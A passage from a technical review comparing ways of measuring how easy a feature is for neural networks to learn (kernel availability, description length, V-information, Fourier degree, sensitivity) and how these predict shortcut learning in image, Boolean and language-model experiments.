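The two papers also measure strength differently. In the regression analysis, a spurious feature is simple if its variance is large along one direction. When the paper tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by evening out the variance of the backgrounds across directions, the model learned less of the spurious correlation. The test measured the largest variance along any one direction as a share of the total, to exclude the effect of a pattern's overall size. So a background can be easy because its pixels vary together in a few consistent ways,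 as well as because it covers a large area.

In the same analysis, when there is enough data and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data also lets the model learn some spurious correlation. A designer who tunes the penalty on such data might therefore choose a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

### Measuring availability on real images

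Hermann and colleagues could set the availability of a feature in synthetic data, but they had no way to measure it in a given photograph. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (February 2026) proposes a measure based on the neural tangent kernel. The paper begins with linear networks and data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The networks learn patterns with larger eigenvalues sooner, and the eigenvalues are larger for directions that point towards clusters with more examples. The networks therefore learn a shortcut first if it holds for most of the data.

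The clusters also affect what the network has learned by the end of training. If their centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k is, apart from its sign,

w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at distance 1 and σ² is also 1, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5 per cent gets 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so cluster size matters much less. The kernel proof of Hermann and colleagues leaves this effect out because it assumes that each class is almost a point.

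The paper concludes that linear networks can take shortcuts under squared error, and that large margins are not the only cause of shortcuts. But its formula describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the statistical optimum as bias, so a network that learns this function may be unbiased by their standard, even though it can still fail when the correlation changes.

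For real networks, the paper defines the availability of a labelling g, a list of +1s and −1s for n training images, as

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

K is the n-by-n table of kernel values for all pairs of images, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A is high when the images that g puts in the same class are ones the network treats as similar. In a version of MNIST with a patch in the corner of some images, A rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels. This agrees with the results for the enlarged circle.

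On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut had a higher A than the true label, but this evidence is weakened because the paper defined the shortcut labelling after training, to match the network's predictions on test images. On Waterbirds, this labelling separates waterbirds on water from all other images, so it depends on the bird as well as the background. The result shows that labellings a network comes to predict fit its kernel well, but it does not quite show that backgrounds are more available than birds.

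The paper also reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label. This is probably because when colour and digit agree more often, images of the same colour also have more similar shapes, so the kernel gives them a higher similarity. "Availability" was meant to separate ease from predictivity, but this measure does not fully separate them. A high value may partly reflect how well the shortcut predicts the label.

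Availability also depends on the network's starting weights. In pictures of dogs and cats where fur colour was the shortcut, colour was more available than the type of animal to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The order reversed when the same architecture was first pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats.

### Directions an architecture barely responds to

Two features can be equally strong in the input and still differ in how easily a network learns them. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) measures how strongly the output of an untrained network responds to small changes in each direction of the input, averaged over many random starting weights. A fully connected network responds about equally in all directions, while convolutional networks and vision Transformers respond strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

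To test whether this affects learning, the paper relabelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along one chosen direction. All the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Their test accuracy was much lower for directions with a weak response, which suggests that they had memorised the training images instead of learning the rule.

In a further experiment, either a simple feature or a complex one could separate the classes. The simple feature was a direction along which a straight cut separated the classes perfectly. The complex feature lay in a plane perpendicular to that direction, where the classes formed two concentric circles and separating them required a curved boundary. The circles always lay in directions with a strong response, while the direction of the simple feature varied.

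When the linear feature also lay in a direction with a strong response, the networks used it and did no better than chance on the circles alone. As the response in that direction weakened, they gradually began relying on the circles. The linear feature stayed the same size and needed fewer straight pieces than the circles, so neither its amplification nor its number of pieces can explain the switch.

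Hermann and colleagues avoided this complication in their vector experiments because fully connected networks have no strongly preferred directions and the features pointed in random directions. In an image network, availability depends on both the feature's amplification and how strongly the architecture responds in the feature's direction.

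## Easy as whatever a given model learns readily

A feature's availability depends on the network as well as the input, so some researchers conclude that a feature is easy only relative to a particular model, and they measure ease by training that model.

In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) give a small example in which the easier of two rules depends on the network. They trained networks on four nine-letter strings, such as aaaabaaaa, with the middle letter as the answer. The middle letter is also the fifth, so two rules fit the training data. On strings of other lengths, all 100 convolutional networks followed the "fifth letter" rule. Of 100 Transformers, 69 followed the "middle letter" rule without error, and none consistently followed the "fifth letter" rule.

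### What an untrained network already represents

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured ease before training the networks. They passed images through networks with random weights and fitted a linear decoder, a single layer that predicts a feature from a network's activations. The more accurate the decoder is on new images, the more decodable the feature.

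Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. In the upper layers of two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on images in which two features each determined the label. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when those were the two features, and shape was more decodable than texture. The less decodable feature in the pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

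Decodability before training predicted both outcomes, but a measure unrelated to training would predict both correctly by chance a quarter of the time. The test also measured what the trained networks represented, not which feature their answers depended on.

A second experiment directly tested which feature a network relied on, using strings of 32 bits. A linear rule could extract the easy feature from one half of the bits, while extracting the hard feature from the other half required an exclusive-or, the two-bit case of parity. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the hard feature. The easy feature was again easier to decode before training.

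Decodability from an untrained network takes little compute to measure, but it reflects only what the random weights preserve. For example, a four-bit parity and a ten-bit parity may both be undecodable before training, although the network learns the four-bit parity far sooner.

### The number of bits it takes to learn a feature

A finer measure counts how much a learner has to be told about the labels before it can predict them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what they contain. Kharitonov and Chaabouni explain the underlying code with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob:

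1. Both have all the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. They agree on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first label, which costs one bit if there are two equally likely classes. Both train on it and end up with identical networks.
3. Alice uses the network's prediction to encode the next label. If the network gave that label probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99.
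4. Both train again with the new label, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

The total is the description length of the labels for that learner. It equals the area under a curve that plots the learner's loss on each new example against the number of examples seen so far. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples therefore costs few bits. (In practice, researchers send labels in blocks, because retraining after every example takes too long.)

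This measure gives the size of a preference as well as its direction. For a Transformer, labelling further strings by the middle-letter rule took about 7 bits, and labelling them by the fifth-letter rule took 51. For a convolutional network, the middle-letter rule took 292 bits and the fifth-letter rule took almost none.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used description length to explain why a language model can encode information and still not use it. Probes can recover who did what to whom from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet when researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on one task) to predict whether one sentence implies another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". It relied on the overlap in words between the two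 sentences, which gave the right answer for 90 per cent of the training examples with such overlap.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two factors determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The first is extractability, meaning how few bits the model needs to learn the feature. The second is the evidence against the spurious feature, meaning the share of training examples in which it appears without the core feature. They divided the spurious feature's description length, the number of bits needed to learn it, by the core feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. They measured each feature while holding the other constant, so the two did not compete during measurement.

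Lovering and colleagues tested the proposal on 20 pairs of features in simple English sentences. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". For each pair, they measured the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to become almost perfect. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the ratio was well above 1, models used the core feature even if the training data contained no counterexamples. The ratio leaves much of the variation in GPT-2's results unexplained, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause.

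In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same holds when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a second model scored how positive the text was. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained the core feature and negative text otherwise. In one task the core feature was a rating of at least six out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

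In three tasks the core feature was more extractable than the spurious one, with ratios from 1.33 to 5.64, and GPT-2 needed no counterexamples to avoid being misled. In the three harder tasks, it needed them in 1 per cent of the training prompts at a ratio of 0.65, 5 per cent at 0.57 and 50 per cent at 0.19. But GPT-2 did not always learn the core feature when it learned to ignore the spurious one. Its responses to prompts containing only the core feature improved with more counterexamples in just one of the harder tasks, the one with ratings. These results cover only successful training, because Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to produce a good policy.

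The work of Cruz and colleagues also shows how much a ratio depends on the learner and its inputs. They reused four artificial core features from Lovering and colleagues, each paired with the same spurious feature, the presence of the symbol 2 in a sequence of ten symbols. But they used a small Transformer and the ten digits, where Lovering and colleagues had used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and 50,000 possible symbols.

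| Core feature | Ratio for the LSTM, 50,000 symbols | Ratio for the Transformer, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol 1 occurs | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| The sequence starts with a repeated symbol | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Two neighbouring symbols are equal | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| The first and last symbols are equal | 0.001 | 0.29 |

The features rank in much the same order of difficulty in both settings, but a repeated symbol at the start was about 500 times as hard to learn as the spurious feature in one setting and only about twice as hard in the other. The size of the vocabulary is a likely reason. With ten digits, a network can memorise the ten possible doubles, whereas with 50,000 symbols it has to compare symbols it has seldom seen.

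Description length also increases when a classifier makes confident mistakes. The LSTM needed about 398,000 bits to encode whether the first and last symbols were equal in 200,000 sequences, about twice the 200,000 bits needed if every label is treated as a coin toss. Lovering and colleagues attribute such figures to classifiers that overfitted small early blocks of data and then made confident mistakes.

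Earlier training changes the score too. According to *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), the description lengths of linguistic features fall as a language model reads more text, mostly within the first 100 million words. But a low description length in a trained model does not show that the model uses the feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training methods meant to stop models from using two spurious features, word overlap and negation, made those features easier to extract.

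### Information that a limited decoder can use

Ordinary information theory has no place for ease. If someone encrypts a photograph, the result contains exactly as much information about the animal in it as the original did, but hardly any network could learn to classify it. V-information corrects for this by allowing only a limited family V of decoders. It is the improvement in the best prediction that a decoder in V can make of a feature z once it has seen the input x:

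I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Here H_V(z) is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can reach without seeing x, and H_V(z | x) is the lowest it can reach with x. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used this to score the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took V to be linear decoders and defined a feature's complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1, as one minus its average V-information over the network's layers. A feature that a linear decoder can read perfectly at every layer has a complexity of 0, and one that becomes readable only in the last of 16 blocks has a complexity of about 0.94.

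They scored 10,000 features, each a direction in the activations of the second-to-last layer. The simple ones included detectors for grass, sky, lines and watermarks, and the complex ones included detectors for whiskers, ears and insect legs. Unlike piece counts or Fourier degrees, the score can rank features in ordinary photographs, and it rates the colour of grass as simpler than the parts of an animal. More complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

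Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance, its average contribution to the network's class scores. Important features were not especially simple after one epoch, but after 90 epochs simple features contributed the most. The network's use of a feature may partly explain this trend, because the most important 1 per cent of features became simpler as training went on and were readable at earlier layers. A network that relies heavily on a feature may find a shorter way to compute it, and the feature's measured simplicity would then be a result of that reliance. The list of features also comes from the trained network, so it could not include a feature the network never learned.

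### When a complex feature repays its cost

All the scores so far leave out predictivity. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues puts ease and predictivity in the same unit. To send N labels, one can send a rule first and then correct its errors, at a total expected cost of

L(p) + N · h(p)

L(p) is the number of bits that describe the rule p, and h(p) is the average number of bits per label that remain once the receiver has the rule. For a cheap spurious rule s and a costlier but more accurate core rule c, the two totals are equal when

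N = (L(c) − L(s)) / (h(s) − h(c))

If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the spurious rule but saves 0.2 bits per example, the two rules break even at 2,000/0.2 = 10,000 examples. An ideal compressor would use the spurious rule with fewer examples and the core rule with more.

The number of bits the core feature saves per label falls quickly as exceptions to the spurious correlation become rare. If colour matches the label 75 per cent of the time, encoding each label still takes 0.81 bits once the colour is known. At 95 per cent, the rate in Waterbirds, it takes 0.29 bits. A core feature that is never wrong therefore needs 2.8 times as much data to displace the shortcut at 95 per cent as at 75 per cent. If the correlation has no exceptions, the core feature never displaces the shortcut, however much data there is.

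The formula also offers a way to interpret Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bits. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time saves about 0.25 bits per label over one that is right 80 per cent of the time, or 65 bits over 256 examples. An ideal compressor would therefore choose the more accurate feature, the exclusive-or, only if learning it took at most 65 more bits.

### Estimating the cost of a rule

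In theory, L(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. No general method can calculate that length, and it takes no account of the learner: a long parity has a short description but is hard for gradient training to learn. Marty and colleagues therefore estimate L(p) from the learner's own progress:

1. Build a dataset in which only one feature is informative, by randomly shuffling all the others.
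2. Train new networks on more and more of this data, and record the loss of each on examples it has not seen.
3. Subtract the loss that remains once more data no longer helps, and add up the excess over all examples.

The excess builds up while the learner is still learning, and it is used to measure how complex the rule is. Labels that stay unpredictable after training count towards h(p) instead. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, even if that takes many training steps.

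Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a variant of Colored MNIST whose images come from two environments. In the first, digits in one class are green and those in the other are red. The second reverses the colours. Each environment also has its own set of random patterns, and an image can contain one of them as a watermark in its rightmost column of pixels. To use the watermarks, a network has to memorise every pattern in both sets.

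One experiment used no watermarks. The digit always gave the label, and a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so colour was right 75 per cent of the time. Small networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. In another experiment the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label, and the digit was right 85 per cent of the time. Each environment had its own set of 50 watermarks, so a network that had learned all 100 could identify the environment and then use colour to predict the label without error. The networks relied on the digit with moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more.

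More data can therefore stop a model from relying on one spurious feature and later lead it to rely on another. The table shows how this could happen in a single dataset where colour predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time and the digit 85 per cent. The bits per label follow from those rates, but the number of bits needed to describe each rule is made up.

| Rule | Cost of the rule | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 12,000 | Total for 100,000 |
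|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 100 | 0.8 | **900** | 9,700 | 80,100 |
| Digit | 2,100 | 0.6 | 2,700 | **9,300** | 62,100 |
| Watermark and colour | 12,100 | 0 | 12,100 | 12,100 | **12,100** |

The digit gives the shortest total only between 10,000 and about 16,700 examples. Below that range, learning the digit adds too much to the total, and above it, the errors the digit leaves add more than memorising the watermarks would. More data helps against a shortcut that is simple and less predictive than the core feature, but it can do harm if the spurious feature is complex and more predictive.

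Marty and colleagues compared the predicted switching point with the observed one while varying the noise in the features and the number of watermarks. The observed point was the amount of data at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other. The two points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched from colour to watermarks sooner when the colour was noisier and later when there were more watermarks.

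This agreement is unusually close, but the setting was favourable. The networks had only two hidden layers, because the method requires training a new network for each amount of data. The designers could also shuffle each feature separately, which isn't possible with the grass and the cow in a photograph. The theory predicts a sudden switch between features, but the networks switched gradually and used both for a while.

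### Feature strength in language models

Experiments in 2026 applied a related idea to 37 features of text. In one case, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English passages containing code. The model sorted the new passages by language, regardless of whether they contained code.

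The researchers ran this kind of contest for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a single strength score. The difference between two scores predicts how firmly the model will follow one feature over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a result. When one pair was left out, scores calculated from the rest predicted its winner 92.4 per cent of the time. The strongest features included language, and the weakest included whether a passage contained a lie or flattered the user.

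For a linear probe on the model's activations, the predictions were right 96.5 per cent of the time, and there is a simple account of what strength measures. Suppose that changing the language shifts the average activation by a vector u, and adding code shifts it by v. A probe trained on Spanish code against English prose then points roughly along u + v. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (u − v)/2, so its score is

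(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2

The probe relies on language if language shifts the activations more than code does. This account explained fine-tuning less well, and the two methods' feature rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.63.

A network can represent one feature more strongly than another even when it has learned both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing while the networks were learning the hard feature. Training on the hard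 feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A researcher who looked only at the main directions of variation would see two clusters, divided by the easy feature, and might conclude that the network had learned nothing else. The easiest feature to learn also does not always account for the most variation in the representation. In one experiment, ResNets learned colour fastest, but shape accounted for more of the variation in their representations, while colour accounted for more in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let activations skip layers).

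### Is the definition circular?

If "easy" means "learned first", then "networks learn easy features first" is true by definition, which is partly why Qiu and colleagues turned to Boolean functions. Researchers who measure ease by training the model can reply that they score each feature alone, then predict what happens when both are present. That prediction can be wrong, since a network that learns colour from fewer examples than shape might still use both when both are available, or rely on whichever is more predictive.

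How well this reply works depends on how separate the score is from the outcome. Hermann and Lampinen's decodability avoids the charge because they measured it before training. Lovering and colleagues trained the same model for the score and for the outcome, but on different data, and none of the data for the score set the two features against each other. Feature strength is calculated from the contests themselves, so on its own it only summarises which features won. But the claim that one number per feature is enough to predict contests left out of the calculation could have been false. The charge applies most strongly to the scores of Fel and colleagues, because they describe the same trained network whose preferences they are meant to explain.

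Marty and colleagues make the riskiest prediction, which is the amount of data at which a network will stop using the easier feature. A theory in which networks always use the easier feature would have failed this test. Their theory passed it on small networks and artificial images. For pretrained language models, the evidence is the weaker correlations reported by Lovering and colleagues and the results of Cruz and colleagues on six sentiment tasks.

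Giving each feature its own score also fails in some cases. In the 2026 experiments, a model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood. When the researchers reversed the pairing, so that the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned to sort by confidence. No such scores can predict both results, because the features and the learner were the same each time. These reversals were uncommon and occurred mostly when the two features had related effects on the model's activations.

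A score can predict well without explaining why a network needs so few examples to learn the colour of grass. Piece count, noise, Fourier degree and amplification are possible reasons, and researchers can test each by checking whether it predicts how many bits a given network needs to learn a feature.

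## Whether the measures agree, and which one trained networks follow

The measures don't all rank features in the same order, so whether a paper calls a feature easy can depend on which measure it uses. Scoring a few small features by hand is enough to show this.

The table also includes total influence, or average sensitivity: the average number of input bits whose flipping would change the output. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use it to measure how simple a Boolean function is. The other columns need some conventions:

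- For a function of several bits, one adds up the bits with suitable weights and counts the straight pieces needed along that sum.
- "Errors" is the share of examples that even the best rule based on the feature gets wrong.
- The noise-to-signal ratio is the feature's spread within a class divided by the distance of the class average from zero.
- If a feature is a single noisy number, its sign counts as one bit.

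A dash means that the measure has no clear value for that feature.

| Feature | Straight pieces | Fourier degree | Average sensitivity | Errors (%) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Staircase of three bits | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – | 1 |
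| Noisy linear (10% uninformative) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 7-slab | 6 | – | – | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Label plus noise of variance 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Label plus noise of variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| The previous feature times 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 64 |

### Majority, XOR and parity

By degree, the majority of three bits is harder than the XOR of two. By piece count it is easier. The majority function returns the value that at least two of the bits share, and its expansion is

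½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

The last term multiplies three bits, so the majority has degree 3. The three bits add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the majority is positive exactly when the sum is, so one straight cut separates the classes. XOR is the product x₁x₂ and has degree 2, but it needs two cuts on the sum of its bits. As the sum goes from −2 to 0 to 2, the class changes from positive to negative and back. No other weighting of the bits reduces this to one cut.

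The order reverses because degree depends only on the longest term, however little that term matters. The majority function without x₁x₂x₃ still has the right sign on every input. Average sensitivity accounts for the weight of each term, because it is the sum over all terms of the squared weight times the number of bits in the term. It is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 for the majority and 2 for XOR, so it ranks the two functions in the same order as the piece count.

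The table uses the threshold version of the staircase. It has the same degree as the majority, but the same piece count and average sensitivity as XOR. (The staircase's two pieces lie along the sum 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃.) The staircase is therefore harder than XOR by degree, easier by leap (1 versus 2), and tied with it on piece count and average sensitivity.

Among parities, all these measures agree. Changing one bit from −1 to +1 raises the sum of the bits by 2 and reverses the sign of their product. For k bits, the sum takes k + 1 values, from −k to k, and the class alternates from one value to the next. A parity of k bits is therefore a (k + 1)-slab along the sum of its bits and needs k straight pieces. No other weighting needs fewer, because one can go from the string with the lowest weighted sum to the string with the highest by flipping each bit once, and each of the k flips changes the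 class. Degree, leap and average sensitivity are also k.

A longer parity is more complex by all of these measures, so experiments that vary only the parity's length, such as the main one by Qiu and colleagues, can't show which measure matters.

### Noise and scale

The noisy linear feature is simpler than the 7-slab by piece count. The 7-slab is simpler if we rank features by noise, defined as the share of labels a feature gets wrong, as in the model of Chen and colleagues.

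The noise-to-signal ratio of Yang and colleagues gives yet another result. In the noisy linear feature, the average of each class lies 0.495 from zero and the standard deviation within a class is about 0.30, so the ratio is 0.6. Both classes of the slab average zero, so the formula gives it a signal of zero, although the slab predicts every label. The ratio was designed for features whose average differs between classes. For other features, two measures of "noise" can disagree as sharply as noise and piece count do.

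The last three features are all linear. The first two differ only in their noise, so piece count, degree and sensitivity cannot distinguish them. The noisier feature also predicts the label less well, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues.

Multiplying a feature by 64 changes only the last column of the table, but it raises the variance of the noise by a factor of 4,096. Hermann and colleagues found that non-linear networks over-rely on amplified features, yet someone who compared raw variances would conclude that the amplified feature was far harder to use. The spurious-core information ratio does not apply here because it assumes signals of equal size.

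### What networks learn when the measures disagree

Degree is a poor predictor of which functions networks learn easily when it conflicts with piece count. Peters and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on majorities of five bits hidden among 20 or 40. Without noise, both learned these reliably from 2,000 examples. Parities of four bits among 20 were much harder, and a large fraction of the runs failed even with 5,000 examples. The five-bit majority has a higher degree than the four-bit parity (5 versus 4), but it needs only one straight piece and has an average sensitivity of about 1.9. Its leap is 1 because each of its bits correlates with the label on its own.

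Average sensitivity can also mispredict which function a network learns faster. A threshold staircase on k bits, where k is odd, has an average sensitivity of (k + 1)/2. With nine bits this is 5, higher than the 4 of a four-bit parity. Yet the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues implies that SGD learns the staircase much faster than the parity when the input is long. Leap is therefore the better predictor of training time on clean, uniformly random bits.

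When noise and piece count disagree about which feature is easier, noise is a poor guide to which one networks use, at least for networks trained by SGD. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, such networks relied on the noisy linear feature and ignored the clean 7-slabs feature. But piece count can't predict which feature a network will use when the features differ only in noise or scale, and those differences also affect what networks use.

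Some of the disagreement also arises because researchers are studying two different questions. Leap concerns how long a network takes to learn a function when there is no other function to learn. Shah and colleagues asked which of several sufficient features a network ends up using. A measure could predict one of these well and the other badly.

### Noise against complexity in Paren's parities

Paren ran the most direct test of how networks trade noise against complexity. Each feature is a string of d bits, and half of them, rounded up, form a hidden parity. The length d sets the feature's availability, and longer strings are less available. Paren set the predictivity α separately, by making the parity give the wrong label on a share 1 − α of the examples, so the noise is the same for short and long parities.

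Paren compared a three-layer fully connected network (MLP) with a small three-block Transformer that read the bits as a sequence. Both trained on batches of 256 examples, either for 10,000 steps or for about 320 passes over the training set, whatever its size. The study took more than 50,000 training runs.

With a single noiseless feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. When every batch was new, it learned 8-bit strings fully and 10-bit strings partly, and performed at chance on strings of 12 bits or more. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings.

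| Training examples | Train, 10,000 steps (%) | Test, 10,000 steps (%) | Train, scaled steps (%) | Test, scaled steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With few examples, the Transformer memorised them. With many examples and only 10,000 steps, it could not even fit the training set. Scaling the steps removed this second problem at 18 bits, and with 240,000 examples the Transformer learned strings of 20 bits. At 22 bits the slowdown was still visible, since training accuracy was 90.4 per cent with 24,000 examples and 77.1 per cent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. (With 8,000 examples the two budgets are identical, so the gap between 75.7 and 70.5 per cent indicates how much the results vary from one set of runs to another.)

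A feature's measured ease can therefore depend on the training budget as well as the network. The Transformer also did better when it trained on a tenth of the data for most of the run and on all of it near the end, though neither the feature nor the full dataset had changed.

Paren then added noise, with predictivities from 60 to 100 per cent, and tested the networks on noiseless data. The MLP did well on long parities with little noise, especially with more data, but on noisy ones it often memorised the wrong labels. The Transformer more often found the parity despite the noise, but more data barely helped it on long strings. Averaged over dataset sizes, the Transformer's accuracy depended less on noise than the MLP's did, and more on string length.

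This matters for any definition of ease that leaves out the learner. If one network tolerates noise better and another tolerates length better, some short, noisy features should be easier than certain long, clean ones for the first network but harder for the second. A definition that gives each feature a single score could not then be right for both networks.

The experiment with two competing features gives only weak support for such reversals. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85 per cent, while Paren varied the other's length from 6 to 12 bits and its predictivity from 50 to 100 per cent. The Transformer did slightly better at learning the fixed feature when the varied one was noisy, and the MLP did slightly better at learning the varied feature when it was long but highly predictive. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks always used the better feature. The MLP still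 trained for 10,000 steps, while the Transformer's steps grew with the data, so the two networks did not get the same amount of training.

Differences were larger in datasets with more features. In one dataset, five short features each predicted the label correctly 60 per cent of the time, so a majority vote of the five would be right 68 per cent of the time. A sixth feature, of up to 14 bits, always predicted the label. With 8,000 examples, both networks had difficulty using the sixth feature once it had 10 bits or more, except when the short features had only two bits each. Training on new examples in every batch helped the MLP but often hurt the Transformer.

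Another dataset had five features, ranging from a 4-bit feature that could classify 60 per cent of the examples to a 12-bit feature that was the only one able to classify them all. No network came close to 100 per cent accuracy. A small Transformer did best with 8,000 examples, at almost 78 per cent, and the MLPs did best with more data. The size of the input may explain part of the difficulty. There are 924 ways to choose six relevant bits from 12, but about 3.8 million ways to choose them from the 40 bits of all five features.

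### What the comparison of architectures can support

Paren's Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It also had weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping, which the MLP lacked, and a third of the MLP's learning rate. Paren chose the sizes so that the same range of parities would be neither trivial nor impossible for either network, and presents the result as a difference between these set-ups, not as a test of which architecture is better.

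These differences weaken the finding about noise more than the finding about length. Weight decay and dropout are standard ways to discourage memorisation, so they could account for some of the Transformer's tolerance of wrong labels. An MLP trained with the same dropout and weight decay would be the obvious control. Parameter count is a less likely explanation for the Transformer's trouble with long strings, because in a separate test with new examples in every batch, an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned strings of 18 bits, while a Transformer with 40,000 struggled with 8. Giving the Transformer the MLP's learning rate did not change the main pattern across dataset sizes.

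All the runs trained small networks on uniformly random bits, using Adam or its variant AdamW. Paren did not test whether the findings carry over to natural data.

### The trap for simple solutions

Peters and colleagues studied another kind of noise, flipping each input bit with probability p and leaving the labels correct. They tested whether a network trained on the corrupted strings would learn the original function. In 300 runs per setting, with varied hyperparameters, the median Transformer beat the best LSTM on odd majorities at modest noise levels. Transformers also succeeded more often than LSTMs on the four-bit parity once there was noise.

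These two functions turn out to be special. For each corrupted string, the best possible guess is the label that the original string most probably had. For parities and odd majorities, this best guess is the original function itself, so a network that minimises its error on noisy data also learns the right function. For most Boolean functions the best guess is a different and simpler function. For a random function of n bits, with n large, its average sensitivity is about

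(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

At p = 0.2 this is 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the original function.

Peters and colleagues trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of ten input bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the original function. They did worse the more the original function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best guess. In the same cases, the simpler function was usually also more accurate on the noisy data, so this doesn't yet show a preference for low sensitivity.

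To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues searched for a function whose best guess was far less sensitive but hardly more accurate. Transformers trained on it converged to the simpler function, which they call a trap. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but because they memorised the training data. When the loss included a term that rewarded sensitivity, Transformers learned the original function, but only for a narrow range of strengths of that term.

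This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the preference and the outcome changed with it. But it can't show that sensitivity is the right measure of simplicity, because the trap was also at least as simple as the original function by piece count. The trap experiment used functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1, so each function divides the sum of the bits into slabs. Averaging over independent bit flips blurs neighbouring slabs together, which can remove switches between classes but cannot add any. The effect also needs a good deal of noise. In the tests with random functions, the best guess was usually the original function when p was below about 0.1.

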